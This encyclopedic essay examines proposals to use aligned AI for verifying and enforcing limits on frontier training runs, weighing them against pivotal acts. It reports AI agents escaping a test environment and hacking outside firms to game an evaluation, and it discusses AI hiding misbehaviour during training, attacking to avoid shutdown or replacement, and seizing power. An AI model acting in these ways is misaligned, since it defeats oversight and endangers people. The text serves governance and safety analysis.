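# Using aligned AI to detect and deter unauthorized frontier training runs

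## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Using aligned AI to detect and deter unauthorized frontier training runs is an AI governance proposal for the period after someone has built a capable, aligned AI system. An aligned system reliably pursues what its legitimate operators intend, even when nobody is watching it. Governments would use the system to look for hidden computing power and to check whether companies and other states keep to agreed limits on AI development. Anyone who expects to be caught has less reason to break those limits. A frontier training run is the large computation that produces a model at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones. It is unauthorized if it breaks a law, a licence condition or an international agreement.

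The proposal addresses a problem that safety research alone does not solve. Even if one developer works out how to build a powerful AI system that behaves as intended, competitors with their own chips and staff may not know the safe method, or may skip it to save months of work. As hardware gets cheaper and techniques spread, more groups can build powerful systems. If a single badly built system could cause a catastrophe, the first developer's success protects people only as long as every later developer also succeeds or something stops those who would fail.

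One answer is a pivotal act, a single drastic action, made possible by advanced AI, that lastingly prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term, has given destroying the world's AI chips as an example. Whoever carried out such an act would not need anyone's consent, and it would have to work only once. But it would also amount to an attack on every other country with a computing industry. Some writers think nothing milder would be enough.

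The other answer is lasting enforcement with AI help. Governments would set limits, watch for violations and respond to them, much as they do with nuclear material or bank fraud, and the aligned system would do a large part of the watching. One version of this needs hardly any AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the premises and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. AI would search this data for possible violations, which people would then review. To be worth adding, an aligned AI would therefore have to do something that a few hundred inspectors could not, such as cover far more sites or read secrets that a state would never show to a foreign official.

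### What a training run consists of

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training creates or changes those numbers by repeatedly feeding the model text, images or practice tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the numbers slightly. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

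A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips working for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and this estimate assumes the project gets 40% of that, as a well-run one might. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips can do the same work in smaller numbers, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance.

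The operator also has to link the chips with very fast networks, because thousands of them share one model during training and must combine their results after every small adjustment. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment. Beyond the building, a developer needs engineers and researchers, a great deal of data, and algorithms, meaning the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model.

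Regulators who want to count something on this list usually choose chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a briefing paper by independent scientists, gives five reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are conspicuous. A government can withhold chips, whereas anyone who obtains data or an algorithm can copy it. Compute can be measured. Few firms control it, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Checking the models would be more direct, but the board judges that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably support claims made to another party.

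Counting chips doesn't reveal how they are used, though. The same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Serving and training have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers improve their models, a model attempts the same tasks many times and the developer then adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Most of that work is inference, which is also how a model serves customers. A chip count also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

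### Five steps

Verification is checking another party's claims about what it is doing. Enforcement requires verification and more. The task has five steps, and a scheme must succeed at all of them to work.

1. *Find the compute.* Some data centers are declared sites, which their owners have reported to the verifying body. The harder job is to find the undeclared ones. AI Frontiers' commentary describes a conventional method: take production and sales records from the chipmakers, subtract what the visible projects declare, and look for the remainder with satellite images and electricity data. An AI system could compare such records on a scale that no human staff could match, provided that someone hands them over.

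2. *Learn what it is doing.* At a known site, the verifier must tell permitted work from forbidden work without walking off with the owner's trade or military secrets. Experts disagree widely about whether devices built into the hardware could do this between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. An AI inspector would be another route: a system that sees the confidential material and reports only whether the operator kept the rules.

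3. *Judge whether it breaks a rule.* A cap on operations needs little more than a meter. A ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research, which AI Frontiers' commentary favors, requires someone to read code and decide what it is for. Errors matter here even when they are rare. A verifier who examines 1,000 data centers a year and wrongly flags 1% of them will accuse ten innocent operators annually, perhaps in a year without a single real violation.

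4. *Respond.* Detection deters nobody unless something follows from it, and it has to come early enough for the response to stop the run. Several treaty drafts propose what that response should be.

5. *Keep this up for years.* The verifier has to cope with better algorithms, new chip designs and changes of government. If smaller and smaller computations become dangerous, it must watch more and more people to achieve the same protection. The AI that does the watching would itself need upgrades, and each upgrade is a frontier training run that somebody has to authorize and check.

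How reliable detection has to be depends on how much the violator hopes to gain. In the simplest model, a violator gains G if the project stays hidden and loses L if inspectors catch it in time, which they do with probability p. The violator expects to lose by cheating when p is greater than G/(G + L). If G equals L, that threshold is 50%. A government that believes secret AI would bring it lasting military dominance may value G at nine times L, which raises the threshold to 90%. The model leaves out a lot, most importantly that leaders misjudge their odds, but it explains why the same monitoring system could deter a company and fail to deter a great power.

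### Three kinds of target

A signatory state that cheats has already accepted inspections and declared most of its chips, so the verifier starts with a baseline and a right to ask questions. But the state also has intelligence services, secure military sites and the power to keep its citizens quiet. It could run a covert project, meaning an AI development effort hidden from the other parties, or misuse a data center that inspectors already visit. The proposal has the most to offer against this kind of violator, because an AI inspector can only work where someone lets it in.

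A state outside the agreement would have no obligation to explain its activities, so other governments would have to monitor it from outside, using satellites and signals intelligence (known in arms control as national technical means) and what they know about its chip purchases. Their possible responses are coercive. AI Frontiers' commentary suggests that the United States or China could slow the other unilaterally through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such measures would be smaller in scale than a pivotal act, but they come close to the unilateral force that enforcement was supposed to make unnecessary.

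Private groups are weaker and more numerous than states. A company or a criminal network has to buy or rent its compute from a supplier, and its government can search its premises. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. The board sees a gap in this system because developers can rent chips in a country that does not take part. Private groups are easy to police as long as a dangerous run takes tens of thousands of chips, but they would become very hard to police if it took a few hundred.

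### Where policy stands in late 2026

No government has publicly agreed to limits on AI training that another government may check, but what was a fringe idea has quickly entered official talks, helped by a security scare. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

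A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later passed 1,300. They warned that AI systems that do AI research could speed up development beyond human understanding or control. They added that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask it to slow AI development.

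The practical meaning of "pacing" remains open. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Analysts would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants a public-private consortium to build test hardware and a fully verifiable data center, and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation. These were still recommendations in 2026, so much of the necessary infrastructure probably does not exist yet.

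Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each AI company, coordinating among democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Of these measures, embedded evaluators are the closest to verification, but they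 require a known company that has let them in. US rules are looser for now. The White House completed a framework for evaluating advanced models in August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes it as voluntary and reports that officials would not disclose its contents.

In late September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication line for AI incidents (statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged coordination on safety,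 while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The firmest result of the meeting was an agreement, reported by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The financial news site BigGo Finance also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but other coverage of the summit does not support this.

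Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. Five days after the summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out how the two sides might turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other could check through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. They describe some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others, and call for more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry before anyone settles on an arrangement.

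## Arguments for enforcement with the help of early aligned systems

The idea of giving this job to an AI system is more than a decade older than the current diplomacy. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined a single AI guardian for the whole world. Daniel Dewey included a project empowered by AI among the possible ways to end the danger for good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described such a project in a world much like today's, with competing companies and ordinary governments. The AI's role shrank from ruler to assistant across these versions, so the argument came to depend more on what people do with its help.

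### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes an AI somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots. The Nanny's builders would give it fixed goals. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, an admittedly arbitrary figure. Humanity would use the time to work out how to build that successor safely.

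Goertzel's case rests on four factual claims and a value judgment. He claims that nobody can practically halt technological progress, and that this progress lets smaller and less capable groups do more damage. He also claims that people will become less and less able to monitor what everyone is building and to step in, and that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to transform the world for the better. His value judgment is that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. The later journal version, Goertzel (2012), *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

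The claim that people cannot keep up with the monitoring is still the main reason to involve AI. Vladimir Nesov immediately disputed the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build, in the discussion under David Althaus's post *LINK* (2011). He replied that it looks even harder than "Friendly AI", a system that stays friendly to people however intelligent it becomes, because the usual difficulties apply to both and the Nanny must also carry out one specific wish. If Nesov is right, anyone who could build a Nanny would have little need for the extra time it was meant to provide.

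Goertzel concedes that the plan would need a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. The first route is itself a pivotal act, even though monitoring follows it. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw after the Nanny took over, when it would be too late to reverse the plan.

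Goertzel's Nanny would be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. To reduce this danger, Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a worldwide "AI police" made of narrow AI, which handles particular tasks and lacks general intelligence. Turchin calls the result a global surveillance state. It would be easier to switch off than Goertzel's Nanny, but somebody would have to command it, and deciding who is a political problem rather than an engineering one.

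### Dewey's four ways to end the risk

*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) argues that if every AI project carries some risk of causing a catastrophe through a fast takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. A fast takeoff is a rise in an AI system's abilities so rapid that people have little time to correct mistakes. With a risk *r* per project, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At 5% per project, humanity would have a 13% chance of surviving 40 of them.

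If enforcement stops nine in every ten projects, only four of the 40 go ahead, and the chance of survival rises to 81%. But if attempts later grow to 400, 40 projects go ahead and the chance falls back to 13%. These figures are only illustrative, since real projects would differ in risk and learn from each other, but they show that imperfect enforcement can be very valuable for a while without ending the risk. To provide lasting protection, enforcement would have to improve over time or be replaced by something else.

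Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, which acts on its own authority
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use AI to do what they could not do otherwise
- a decisive advantage from some other technology

Goertzel's Nanny is a sovereign AI, whereas enforcement with aligned AI combines international coordination with an AI-empowered project. Governments supply the authority, and the AI helps them monitor and analyze. Dewey adds that any workable strategy has to survive government involvement, including the nationalization of AI projects, and cope with developers who can't or won't pay to keep their systems under control.

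### Karnofsky's scenario

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company called Magma that believes it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI is roughly AI that can automate scientific and technical research. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. If Magma goes ahead, its system might be misaligned and seize power, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer might cause the same disaster, which he calls inaction risk.

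*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI development to a race in which a single mine can kill all the runners. If cautious developers quit, the most powerful systems would belong to careless ones. Cautious developers and governments must instead be able to contain careless developers, either by stopping a dangerous system before anyone deploys it or by preventing a deployed system from causing a catastrophe.

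The other main actor in the scenario is a hypothetical International AI Agency, which could be anything from a nonprofit to a treaty organization. It tracks AI projects and presses dangerous ones to change or shut down. Its power comes mainly from its reputation for expertise, which is strong enough that governments usually follow its recommendations. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other, and admits that this is optimistic.

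Before it has a safe system, Magma works mainly on alignment. It protects its models from theft, since a thief would get a powerful system without doing the work to make it safe. It also seeks deals or mergers with competitors to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence about the dangers. Meanwhile, the agency monitors AI companies, with their permission or under a law, and pushes for better safety practices. Both withhold information that would mostly help careless developers catch up.

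A new phase begins once some of Magma's systems are both powerful and safe. These systems do research to help align more powerful successors, which keeps the cautious side ahead, and to make safety methods easier for everyone else to use. They could also design ways for rivals to monitor each other without giving up trade secrets. In one such deal, each project's AI would watch the other project and share only what bears on the risk, which would be an early form of the AI inspector.

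The systems also analyze intelligence. Magma searches public data and data from its products for signs that misaligned AI is at work. With enough legal authority, the agency could demand access for monitoring AIs in places it cannot otherwise observe. Governments could look for dangerous projects abroad, much as the United States looks for signs of secret nuclear weapons programs. Karnofsky expects serious technical and political obstacles but does not work through them. He describes where AI would be useful if it were good enough, without settling whether it would be.

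Hardening means making the world more difficult to attack. Safe systems find and repair software flaws before a hostile system can exploit them, and they compete with it for money and influence. For example, IFP has proposed that American AI companies give the maintainers of important open-source software early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. Hardening needs a treaty less than the other parts of the plan do. The research group Forethought points out in *AI tools for existential security* that one party can often speed up beneficial applications like this alone, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may take consensus.

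Better defenses also make deterrence easier. If they reduced a violator's gain from nine times its loss if caught to three times, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 90% to 75%. The cautious side can also increase that loss. Karnofsky suggests that it might offer its AI products only to states that let the agency monitor for dangerous projects and shut them down. A state that cheated would then lose access to technology its economy had come to depend on.

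If these measures could not stop a dangerous deployment, the agency might recommend that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including military threats and cyberattacks. Karnofsky warns that a clumsy approach could backfire, because a government that learns how powerful AI is about to become may decide to build it before its rivals do. The scenario's last phase begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. People could still misuse AI systems that do what their users want, for instance to seize power.

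### The argument step by step

Together, these proposals support the following argument. The premises in italics carry most of the weight.

1. After one developer has built a powerful and safe AI system, others will still try to build powerful systems without adequate safeguards.
2. Unless someone stops or contains them, at least one of these attempts will probably end in catastrophe.
3. *The cautious side has a lead: its safe systems are ready well before anyone else can finish a comparable unsafe one.*
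4. *The cautious side's systems really are safe, even when they handle secret material and nobody can fully check their work.*
5. *Most AI compute belongs to the cautious side or is open to its inspection.*
6. With this lead and access, safe systems can help to find most forbidden projects before they finish, and to contain the results of those they miss.
7. *Governments act on the warnings quickly and firmly enough to stop the projects.*
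8. All this would do less harm than a pivotal act.

Therefore, governments should use early aligned systems to detect and deter unauthorized training runs, and they do not need a pivotal act as long as the premises hold.

Karnofsky's scenario assumes a lead without arguing that there will be one. The lead available for enforcement is also shorter than the lead in capability, because enforcement can begin only when the safe system is ready for work. A company that is nine months ahead and spends six of them on safety testing has three months left for enforcement, and more testing would leave it less.

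The hardest premise to confirm may be that the systems are safe. As Karnofsky explains, punishing bad behavior during training could teach an AI to hide it until it has a good chance of overpowering people. This would be especially bad in an inspector, because it would have access to every party's most sensitive sites and governments would rely on its reports to decide whom to act against. Safety would also have to be confirmed again after each upgrade, since methods that worked on one system may fail on a more capable one.

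Of the argument's premises, governments can do most about the one concerning compute, through export controls and inspection agreements. But that premise would give the argument little support if dangerous training runs came to need few chips.

AI cannot make the political decision to act. An agency that relies on its reputation can be ignored even if it is right, particularly when its warning concerns an ally or a nuclear power. As one remedy, Karnofsky mentions having Congress authorize the president in advance to act on the agency's formal recommendations. That would save time, but a false alarm could then do damage before anyone questioned it.

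The claim that safe systems could find most unauthorized projects and contain the rest depends on how well they can do both tasks, which can be determined only through trials. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubt that the systems' help would be enough.

### How much lead and how much compute?

Suppose a coalition of governments and companies finishes a safe system today. If no one intervenes, a violator will finish a comparable but unsafe one in a year. The coalition has 10 million H100-equivalents and the violator has 100,000. The coalition needs three months to get its members to agree on how to use the system, two months to find the hidden project, and two more for governments to decide on a response and carry it out. These durations are invented, but none is unusually long for international politics.

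Enforcement then takes seven months and leaves five to spare, enough to recover from a false lead or a failed first response. The coalition could also survive missing some runs. If containing a hostile AI takes ten times the compute that the AI itself can use, the coalition could manage this with a tenth of its chips, though nobody knows the real multiple. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examined whether aligned AI could hold off hostile AI and found the balance uncertain, so by its analysis an existential threat could remain even after someone has solved alignment.

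A violator could still be dangerous even if the coalition has 100 times as much compute. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The coalition's advantage could also shrink. If the violator got hold of just 4% of the coalition's chips, it would have 500,000 to the coalition's 9.6 million, and the ratio would fall from 100 to about 19.

**If the lead is two months**, the violator finishes before the coalition has agreed to start looking. A faster AI would not help, because the political steps would take five months even if the search were instant. Doing the politics beforehand would help. Suppose governments have already agreed on how to use the system and have authorized a response that takes two weeks. The coalition then has about six weeks to find the project, so an AI that cuts the search from two months to one would let it finish in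 time. The AI's speed therefore helps most when governments have already removed their own delays, which is a lot to ask of them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid AI progress will force decisions on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. A short lead would also tempt the coalition to skimp on testing the system before relying on it.

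**If the ratio is five to one**, the timetable may still work, but missing a project becomes much more dangerous. The violator has 2 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the two sides' combined total. If containing an attacker takes ten times its compute, the coalition could not do it even with every chip it owns. Suppose the coalition finds and stops 90% of projects, and every project it neither stops nor contains ends in catastrophe. At 100 to one, if it also contains 90% of the projects it misses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across ten attempts is 90%. At five to one, with the same detection rate but no containment, the chance is 35%.

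The ratio also affects who the violator is likely to be. A violator with 1% of the compute might be a company or a small state, which a large coalition can pressure. If it has a sixth of the compute, it is probably a great power, perhaps a former member of the coalition. That would be harder to pressure, so the two months set aside for a response may be too short.

With a lead of two months and a ratio of five to one, the coalition would have little time to stop a dangerous project and no means of containing what the project produced. Unless it could persuade the violator to stop, it would have only the last resort in Karnofsky's scenario, military threats and cyberattacks.

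## Arguments that monitoring cannot replace a pivotal act

In Karnofsky's scenario, governments use drastic force only after all gentler measures have failed. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that no gentler measure would work. The essay lists reasons to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work) to kill everyone, and several of them concern what a safe system would have to do to protect people from systems built by others.

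### The "no weak pivotal act" argument

Yudkowsky argues that time is limited because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. In his view, if all the large developers held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. A developer who builds a weak, harmless system has therefore gained very little. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is safe but does not keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

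Somebody must therefore use AI to stop the others, and Yudkowsky claims that no weak system could do it. A "passively safe" AI is one that couldn't do great harm even if its goals were wrong. If people could carry out the plan without such an AI, they would have no reason to wait for it. If the plan takes abilities that people lack, an AI with those abilities is not weak enough to be passively safe. Yudkowsky adds that people cannot stop the other developers themselves today, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would try.

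Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the processors that do most AI work. He doesn't recommend it, because microscopic robots would have to hunt down the chips in a complicated and open world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world, which he thought might otherwise happen in six months or three years. He also expects every act that would work to be politically unacceptable, so he uses an example he doesn't recommend to discuss the scale of the task without having to defend a particular attack. He tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he thinks many clever ones fail. Developers could not rehearse such an act a thousand times, because people would notice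 the first failure.

This argument works best against proposals that rely on the AI being too weak to be dangerous. Enforcement with aligned AI is meant to be safe because the AI is aligned, so the system can be dangerous in principle as long as it reliably does what its operators intend. The required level of ability therefore matters. Reading computer logs and comparing sales records takes far less ability than building microscopic robots to destroy GPUs, and a method that could not align a system capable of building those robots might still be good enough for one that inspects records.

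Yudkowsky's more recent *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) suggests that there is a wide range of capability between an AI too weak to be dangerous and one that could burn all GPUs. It describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as capable of harm on the scale of a state, because Mythos can find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, and adds that Mythos has not visibly run loose. Mythos is clearly too capable to be safe through weakness, yet it could not burn all GPUs. Its behavior so far is thin evidence that a similar system would stay trustworthy with access to every government's secrets, but it does suggest that useless and apocalyptic are not the only options.

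### Could governments do it now?

The argument becomes a dilemma when applied to monitoring. Aligned AI would give governments better evidence of violations. But governments willing to act on evidence could count chips and send human inspectors today, and better evidence won't help if they are unwilling to act on it.

Where governments are willing to inspect, Yudkowsky's objection mostly holds against the argument that AI would make inspection cheaper. To use invented numbers, putting 20 resident inspectors in each of 5,000 large data centers would take 100,000 people and, at $200,000 each, cost $20 billion a year. That is not prohibitive compared with the size of an industry in which Nvidia alone, by Yudkowsky's figure, was worth $4.5 trillion. Finding 100,000 people who can read AI training code would be harder than paying them, and AI would help a great deal with that shortage. Still,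 governments that really wanted inspections could start with fewer sites and train more staff.

Intrusive inspections can also deter a government that sincerely wants mutual limits. It may refuse to let a rival's officials read its code because they would remember what they read. Suppose it values the limits at 3 and puts the damage from exposing its secrets to human inspectors at 5. It would refuse, and everyone would conclude that it lacks the will. If an AI inspector reduced the damage to 1, the same government with the same priorities would accept. "We could do it now" is false in this case, because the agreement available now is a different one that would do more damage to the governments that sign it.

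A reader of AI researcher Andrew Critch's essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes a general trade-off between technical and political ability, where a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Yudkowsky's argument treats the political obstacle as fixed until an AI is strong enough to override it, but an AI might instead lower it gradually.

But some governments would refuse inspection because they want the forbidden system for themselves. A better inspector makes these governments less willing, since it is more likely to catch them. They can also say they are protecting secrets, as an honest government would. An offer of AI inspection would at least help distinguish dishonest governments from honest ones, because a government that keeps refusing after its secrets are safe has lost its best excuse. This works only if the government believes that the inspector will keep its secrets,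 which is hard to believe of a system that a rival may have built.

### If governments are unwilling to act

Suppose that monitoring catches 60% of forbidden runs in time, but governments act on only 30% of the warnings. Governments then stop 18% of the runs. Improving detection to 95% would raise this to about 29%, while doubling the share of warnings that governments act on would raise it to 36%. Even perfect detection would stop only 30% of the runs. A violator that stands to gain as much as it could lose is deterred only if its chance of being stopped is above 50%, so under these assumptions an excellent AI inspector would deter almost none of the violators that matter.

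The strength of this objection depends on whether evidence can create the will to act. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks it can help. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. He argues that aligned systems can advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned systems, and use up "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Critch similarly expects developers to discover surprising capabilities before they reach AGI. They could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders could then help bring about regulation.

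But Christiano is not optimistic about governments. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until such systems already pose a serious risk every year, and that the world might respond uselessly even if there were one. In 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of rising to a challenge like this, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. He also notes that international coordination has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Even so, he gives a major policy change much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He thinks that preferring to rely on one company's overwhelming power would require extreme confidence about how governments work.

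Critch calls the usual argument for pivotal acts a fallacy because it assumes that the first company to build safe AGI must do everything itself. Commenters on his essay objected that advocates of pivotal acts have considered regulation and expect it to fail. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and asked what good it does to give the job to the United Nations without any way to make the United Nations care. The commenters seem right that the disagreement is about how likely governments are to respond, which logic alone cannot settle.

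The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, which is fast for diplomacy. Alarm had led to talks, but by the end of November neither country had publicly accepted a limit that the other could check.

Monitoring also supplies a different kind of evidence from the kind that persuades governments to make rules. A demonstration that unaligned AI is dangerous may persuade governments to sign an agreement. But to act on a report that a particular country is secretly training a forbidden model, they would have to confront that country, which will be easier if they have already promised each other how they will respond.

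A pivotal act only partly avoids the problem of political will. Christiano notes that a company powerful enough to restrict computers worldwide could also dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard they would fight back. The plan works only if governments that are too slow to pass a ban are also too slow to stop a company from overpowering them. That could happen if AI abilities jump so suddenly that nobody has time to react. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, whereas Christiano expects AI to get better at research gradually and visibly, which would give governments more warning.

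### Attack, defense and the cost of one miss

Steven Byrnes doubts that stopping nearly every forbidden project would be enough, even if governments had the will to do it. His 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that attack may be easier than defense, that law and consent constrain well-behaved AI systems and their owners but not a hostile system, and that a single failure may be fatal.

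These difficulties combine in biology. A hostile AI trying to cause a pandemic needs one pathogen that spreads well. The defenders need to detect it, design a vaccine, build factories and persuade billions of people to cooperate. Their AI might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but greater intelligence would not speed up the steps that need other people's permission. The AI still could not search a private laboratory without a warrant or vaccinate people who refuse. Similarly, even a perfect software patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

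Nobody knows how large an advantage attackers have overall, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the question as open. It cites one study that finds attackers ahead in biosecurity, with AI perhaps increasing their lead, and warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up offensive abilities. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that a preemptive strike makes sense only if defenders can't realistically withstand an attack. If defense is easier than attack, building defenses makes at least as much sense as striking first. However, the balance is likely to vary by field, and good cybersecurity defenses don't help against an attacker who can use biological weapons instead.

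Christiano objects more to the setting of these stories than to the asymmetry. They place one extraordinarily powerful AI in a world otherwise like today's. He expects slightly weaker systems to have existed for some time before any system can easily overpower humanity with microscopic machines. Those weaker systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research. If the research has gone well, a hostile AI that escapes detection faces much stronger defenders than Yudkowsky imagines.

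How much one missed project matters therefore depends on how far behind it is and how quickly the defenders can prepare. Suppose it trails the coalition by 12 months. When the coalition's system learns to design a new weapon, the coalition has a year to prepare before the hidden system can do the same. If a defense takes nine months to develop and install, it will be ready in time. If it takes 18 months, the world is exposed for six months, however far ahead the coalition's AI is in other respects. If there is no workable defense, the lead only postpones the danger. So the lag protects only against threats that people can defend against within that time. Estimating the lag requires estimating hidden compute.

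A weak AI might also attack when it has little chance of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it may prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. So deterrence might work on the people running a covert project but fail on the AI they build. However, an early attack by a weak AI is the kind that a prepared coalition could most easily defeat, and it would give governments a strong reason to take the next warning seriously.

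*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if developers learn to make AGI obey its owners and nobody carries out a pivotal act, the number of systems able to improve themselves will probably keep growing. By Dewey's arithmetic, even a small risk from each project that monitoring misses would eventually add up to a large one. Byrnes's claim need not be true of every miss to be a serious problem for a scheme meant to last for decades.

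### Critch's alternative: many institutions

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe system that causes it. But he denies that the first developer should therefore destroy its competitors' hardware.

Critch argues that such a plan would do harm long before any attack. The company would have to hire people who tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Outsiders would hesitate to work with it, and colleagues would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company did get a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them. Critch supports having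 tools that can shut down runaway AI in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

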